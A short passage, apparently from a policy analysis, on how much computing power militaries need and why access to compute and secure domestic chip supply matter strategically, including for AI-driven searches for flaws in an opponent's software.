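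Military needs are harder to assess, because governments don't publish how much computing power their armed forces use. Analysing images or planning supplies probably takes a small part of one million H100-equivalents, and a secure domestic source may matter more than having the fastest chips. STEEL Team and colleagues similarly say that chips that are merely good enough can still matter strategically in security-sensitive work. The lag matters more for tasks where the better model wins, such as finding unknown flaws in an opponent's software. If both sides have similar models, the ratio of their computing power matters, because the side with more can run more copies and search more software in the same time.
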